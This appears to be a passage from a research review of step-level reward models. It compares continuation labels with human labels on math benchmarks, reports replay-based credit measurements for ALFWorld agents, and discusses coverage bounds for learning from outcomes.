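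Continuation labels can also mark correct steps as errors. Zhang and colleagues label a step correct if at least one of eight new endings reaches the right answer. If each ending has only a 5% chance of success after a correct step, all eight fail with probability $0.95^8 = 0.66$, so about two thirds of such steps get an error label. With a 50% chance of success, only 0.4% do.

Continuation labels should therefore work well on easy problems and badly on hard ones. The table compares the experimental models trained on continuation labels with those trained on human labels.

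| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, continuation labels | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| F1, human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Flawless solutions passed, continuation labels | 91.2% | 71.9% | 41.3% | 54.4% |
| Flawless solutions passed, human labels | 95.3% | 90.1% | 87.3% | 86.3% |

The scorer trained on continuation labels did better than the one trained on human labels on grade-school problems, but much worse on olympiad problems, where it rejected about half of the flawless solutions. Unlucky endings can't be the only cause of the poor results, because another scorer, trained on a public set of continuation labels, was too lenient. It passed 95% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4% of the errors.

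Continuation labels can also be too high. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that this happens when the model takes a wrong step and later corrects itself, and proposes lowering the labels of such steps.

The evidence from simulated robots supports the third prediction, and the evidence from mathematics is consistent with it. None of the mathematics studies included the more decisive test of adding a harmless habit to failed solutions.

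### Do retrained scorers agree?

These studies did not directly test the fourth prediction, that retrained scorers would agree more on outcomes than on steps, because none of them trained several scorers on random samples of the same episodes and compared the steps they flagged.

Early and colleagues trained each model ten times, and their standard errors roughly show how much its accuracy varied. For the model that predicts the return from its final memory, step accuracy varied more than return accuracy on all five tasks. On Timer, the standard error was 59% of the average step error but 21% of the average return error. On Charger, the figures were 43% and 18%.

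The models that add up step scores showed no such pattern. Variation in accuracy also doesn't measure disagreement, since two scorers can be equally accurate and still flag different steps.

### Replaying an agent's steps

When a language model acts as an agent, an episode can be much longer than a mathematical solution. *From Reasoning to Agentic* notes that if every step gets the same credit, a wrong tool call at turn 3 causes dozens of correct later actions to be penalized as much as the mistake itself. In a simulated environment, however, researchers can measure a step's effect by running it again.

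Haiyue Zhang (2026) did this in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, using ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Zhang returned to 172 moments in 43 episodes, ran the original action and four alternatives at each moment, and let the same language model finish the episode 16 times after each action. The effect of a step is the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the alternatives. Zhang then repeated the procedure, for a total of 27,520 replays.

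The two rounds agreed fairly well on the size of the effects (ordinary correlation 0.736) but much less on how to rank the 172 moments (rank correlation 0.330). Within single episodes, the median rank correlation was 0.600, though ties left it undefined in 14 of the 43 episodes. Only three of the 172 effects differed clearly from zero in the second round, so even 80 replays per moment may be too few to tell which steps mattered.

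The study also compared two kinds of step score with an earlier set of replays that ran each action only three times. Scores from a large language model acting as a judge had a median rank correlation of 0.114 with the measured effects (95% interval 0.027 to 0.168). Hindsight credit, which scores an action by how likely it looks once the outcome is known, had a correlation of 0.019, and its interval included zero. Noise in the replays would lower both figures, so the true correlations may be higher.

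A more practical test used each score to pick steps to change in 30 failed episodes. The first round of replays determined which alternative action to try at each step. Changing the steps picked by hindsight credit raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points compared with repeating the original action, but by only 3.3 points compared with changing a randomly chosen step (interval −2.1 to 13.3). Most of the benefit may have come from trying a better action rather than from choosing the right step.

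The study shows that an agent can recover from failures with the help of step scores that may be little better than random at finding the important step. It doesn't directly test the predictions, because neither score came from a model trained on a fixed set of outcomes.

### Imperfect step rewards that still improved policies

Early and colleagues used their inferred rewards to train agents. Agents trained on rewards from the most accurate model performed most like agents trained on the true rewards, and outperformed them on Timer and Lunar Lander. Early and colleagues suggest that some errors in the inferred reward may have made it easier to learn from. But the agents also received the model's memory as an extra input, so the inferred rewards may not fully explain their performance.

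Average step error poorly predicted what the agents would learn. On Lunar Lander, the most accurate model had only 21% lower step error than the model that adds up scores from memory alone. Agents trained with either model learned to land, but only those trained with the more accurate one reliably learned to hover.

Uesato and colleagues also trained language models against their outcome-trained scorer. Of these models' solutions with right answers, 5.5% contained a reasoning mistake, compared with 12.4% for models trained directly on final answers. The comparison is noisy because the human raters often disagreed. If a mistake counts only when both raters marked it, the figures are 2.6% with the scorer and 2.1% with final answers. This scorer's step judgments were also fairly accurate, so the result doesn't show that training against an inaccurate scorer would work.

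Step rewards can come from sources other than outcomes. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* scored every step an agent took with a general-purpose decision model that wasn't trained on the task. Training with these scores improved agents, with the largest gain over GRPO. The agents stopped taking idle actions within a dozen rounds of training and searched new places instead of returning to old ones. But the raw scores weren't enough, and what the agents learned depended on the baseline, the reference value subtracted from each score.

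Step scores can also be wrong without harming training. Haiyue Zhang points out that if a baseline depends only on what happened before the action, subtracting it can change the order of the scores across an episode without changing what the agent learns on average. Good training results are therefore weak evidence that the scores rank steps correctly.

The same distinction explains why these measurements don't contradict Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, who prove that with good coverage, learning from outcomes needs only moderately more data than learning from step labels. Their bound limits the error in a policy's predicted total reward, not in the score of any single step. For a solution that is simply right or wrong, a reward function that gives the whole outcome to the last step and 0 to every other step satisfies their assumptions and predicts every total reward perfectly, but it doesn't show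 where any mistake is.

Their coverage condition looks mild because it concerns single actions, not whole episodes. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions 20 times, the choices in the data are random, and a new policy always takes the first action. The policy's full sequence of choices appears in only about one in a million episodes in the data. But if the agent's state records only how many choices it has made, the policy takes the first action in each state only twice as often as it was taken in the data, so $C = 2$.

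In written reasoning, the state is all the text so far. The text before the last of the 20 choices is therefore extremely rare in the data, and $C$ is again about a million. This is the exponential growth that Emadi objected to. When a policy is trained on the inferred rewards, the guarantee also requires good coverage of every policy that training might produce, including those that exploit the reward's mistakes.
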